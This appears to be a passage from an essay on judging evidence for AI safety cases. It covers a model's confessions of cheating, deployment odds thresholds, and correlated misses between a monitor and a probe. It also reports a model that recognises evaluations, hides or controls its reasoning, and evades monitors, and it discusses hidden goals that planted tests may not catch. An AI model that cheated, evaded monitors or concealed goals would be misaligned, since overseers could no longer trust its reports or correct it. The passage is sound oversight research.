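The first row assumes that a model that doesn't deny cheating admits it. A denial barely changes the overseer's suspicion that the model cheated, but an admission more than triples it. That increase easily justifies spending an hour on the web server's logs, provided the auditor didn't suggest the confession. To use an admission as a lead, the overseer needs to know only that the transcript is genuine and that the model doesn't confess to everything.

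A reason to deploy has to meet a standard that reflects the harm of being wrong. Kaur derives one from decision theory. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the overseer should deploy only when the odds of safety are at least 100 to 1. Suppose the overseer in the invented case adopts that standard for accepting the test score. The developer passes if the monitor and the probe miss runs independently, which makes the odds 157 to 1, but fails if they have shared misses, which lower the odds to 52 to 1.

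*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also ties the amount of evidence required to how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and what alternatives exist. It recommends setting the standard before testing where possible, and warns against averaging, because strength on one dimension can hide a serious weakness on another. So in the five-part foundation, a flawless log can't make up for an unknown training history.

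When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, the same work suggests asking whether an action would be justified under each of them. An overseer who doesn't know how often the two detectors fail together could discard the test score and give the model a new test. That would be justified whether the doubt was 0.6 or 1.9 per cent, while accepting the score would be justified only at 0.6 per cent.

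### Models too capable to measure

One objection is that nobody can know these probabilities for the models that matter most. A highly capable model may cheat in ways that researchers wouldn't think to plant, and may recognise the cases they do plant. Its predecessor's error rates may not apply to it. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra could do many more tasks without writing reasoning, and had substantially more control over the reasoning it did write. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that it is hard to be confident in the alignment of a model so aware of evaluations and so good at evading monitors, although Astra behaves much better than its predecessor in everyday use.

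The objection is right that these numbers are hard to find, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to rely on the evidence. If nobody can say how likely a model that had cheated would be to produce a clean result, the likelihood ratio might be one, so the item gets no weight. An overseer who refuses to estimate the number but still finds the clean result reassuring has assumed a favourable value without saying so.

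Often the overseer only needs to know whether a number is above or below a threshold. In the invented case, the odds stay above 100 to 1 as long as the monitor and the probe both miss fewer than about 9.4 per cent of dishonest runs. The developer could show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below that threshold if both missed 18 out of 300 representative planted violations, but not if both missed 54.

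As models become more capable, a monitor may become better than people at judging transcripts. Li and colleagues point out that its agreement with human labels can then no longer certify it. They suggest checking against evidence independent of both the monitor and the human labels, for example by running a security exploit that the model reports to see whether it works. In the invented case, the web server's logs could provide that evidence. Such checks work for conduct, which leaves traces, but much less well for hidden goals, which may leave none until the model acts on them.

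For hidden goals in a model that recognises tests, the objection largely succeeds, because no one can yet confirm that planted cases resemble real ones. Testing also can't provide much evidence about extremely rare harms. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in fewer than about 14 in a million interactions, even 100,000 independent tests without a failure can't halve the odds that a model has that rate of harm rather than half that rate. Kaur would have the developer state this in the safety case, stop building larger benchmarks for that harm, and name the other evidence it is relying on. That evidence might include limits on what the model can access, which an overseer can inspect without asking the model.
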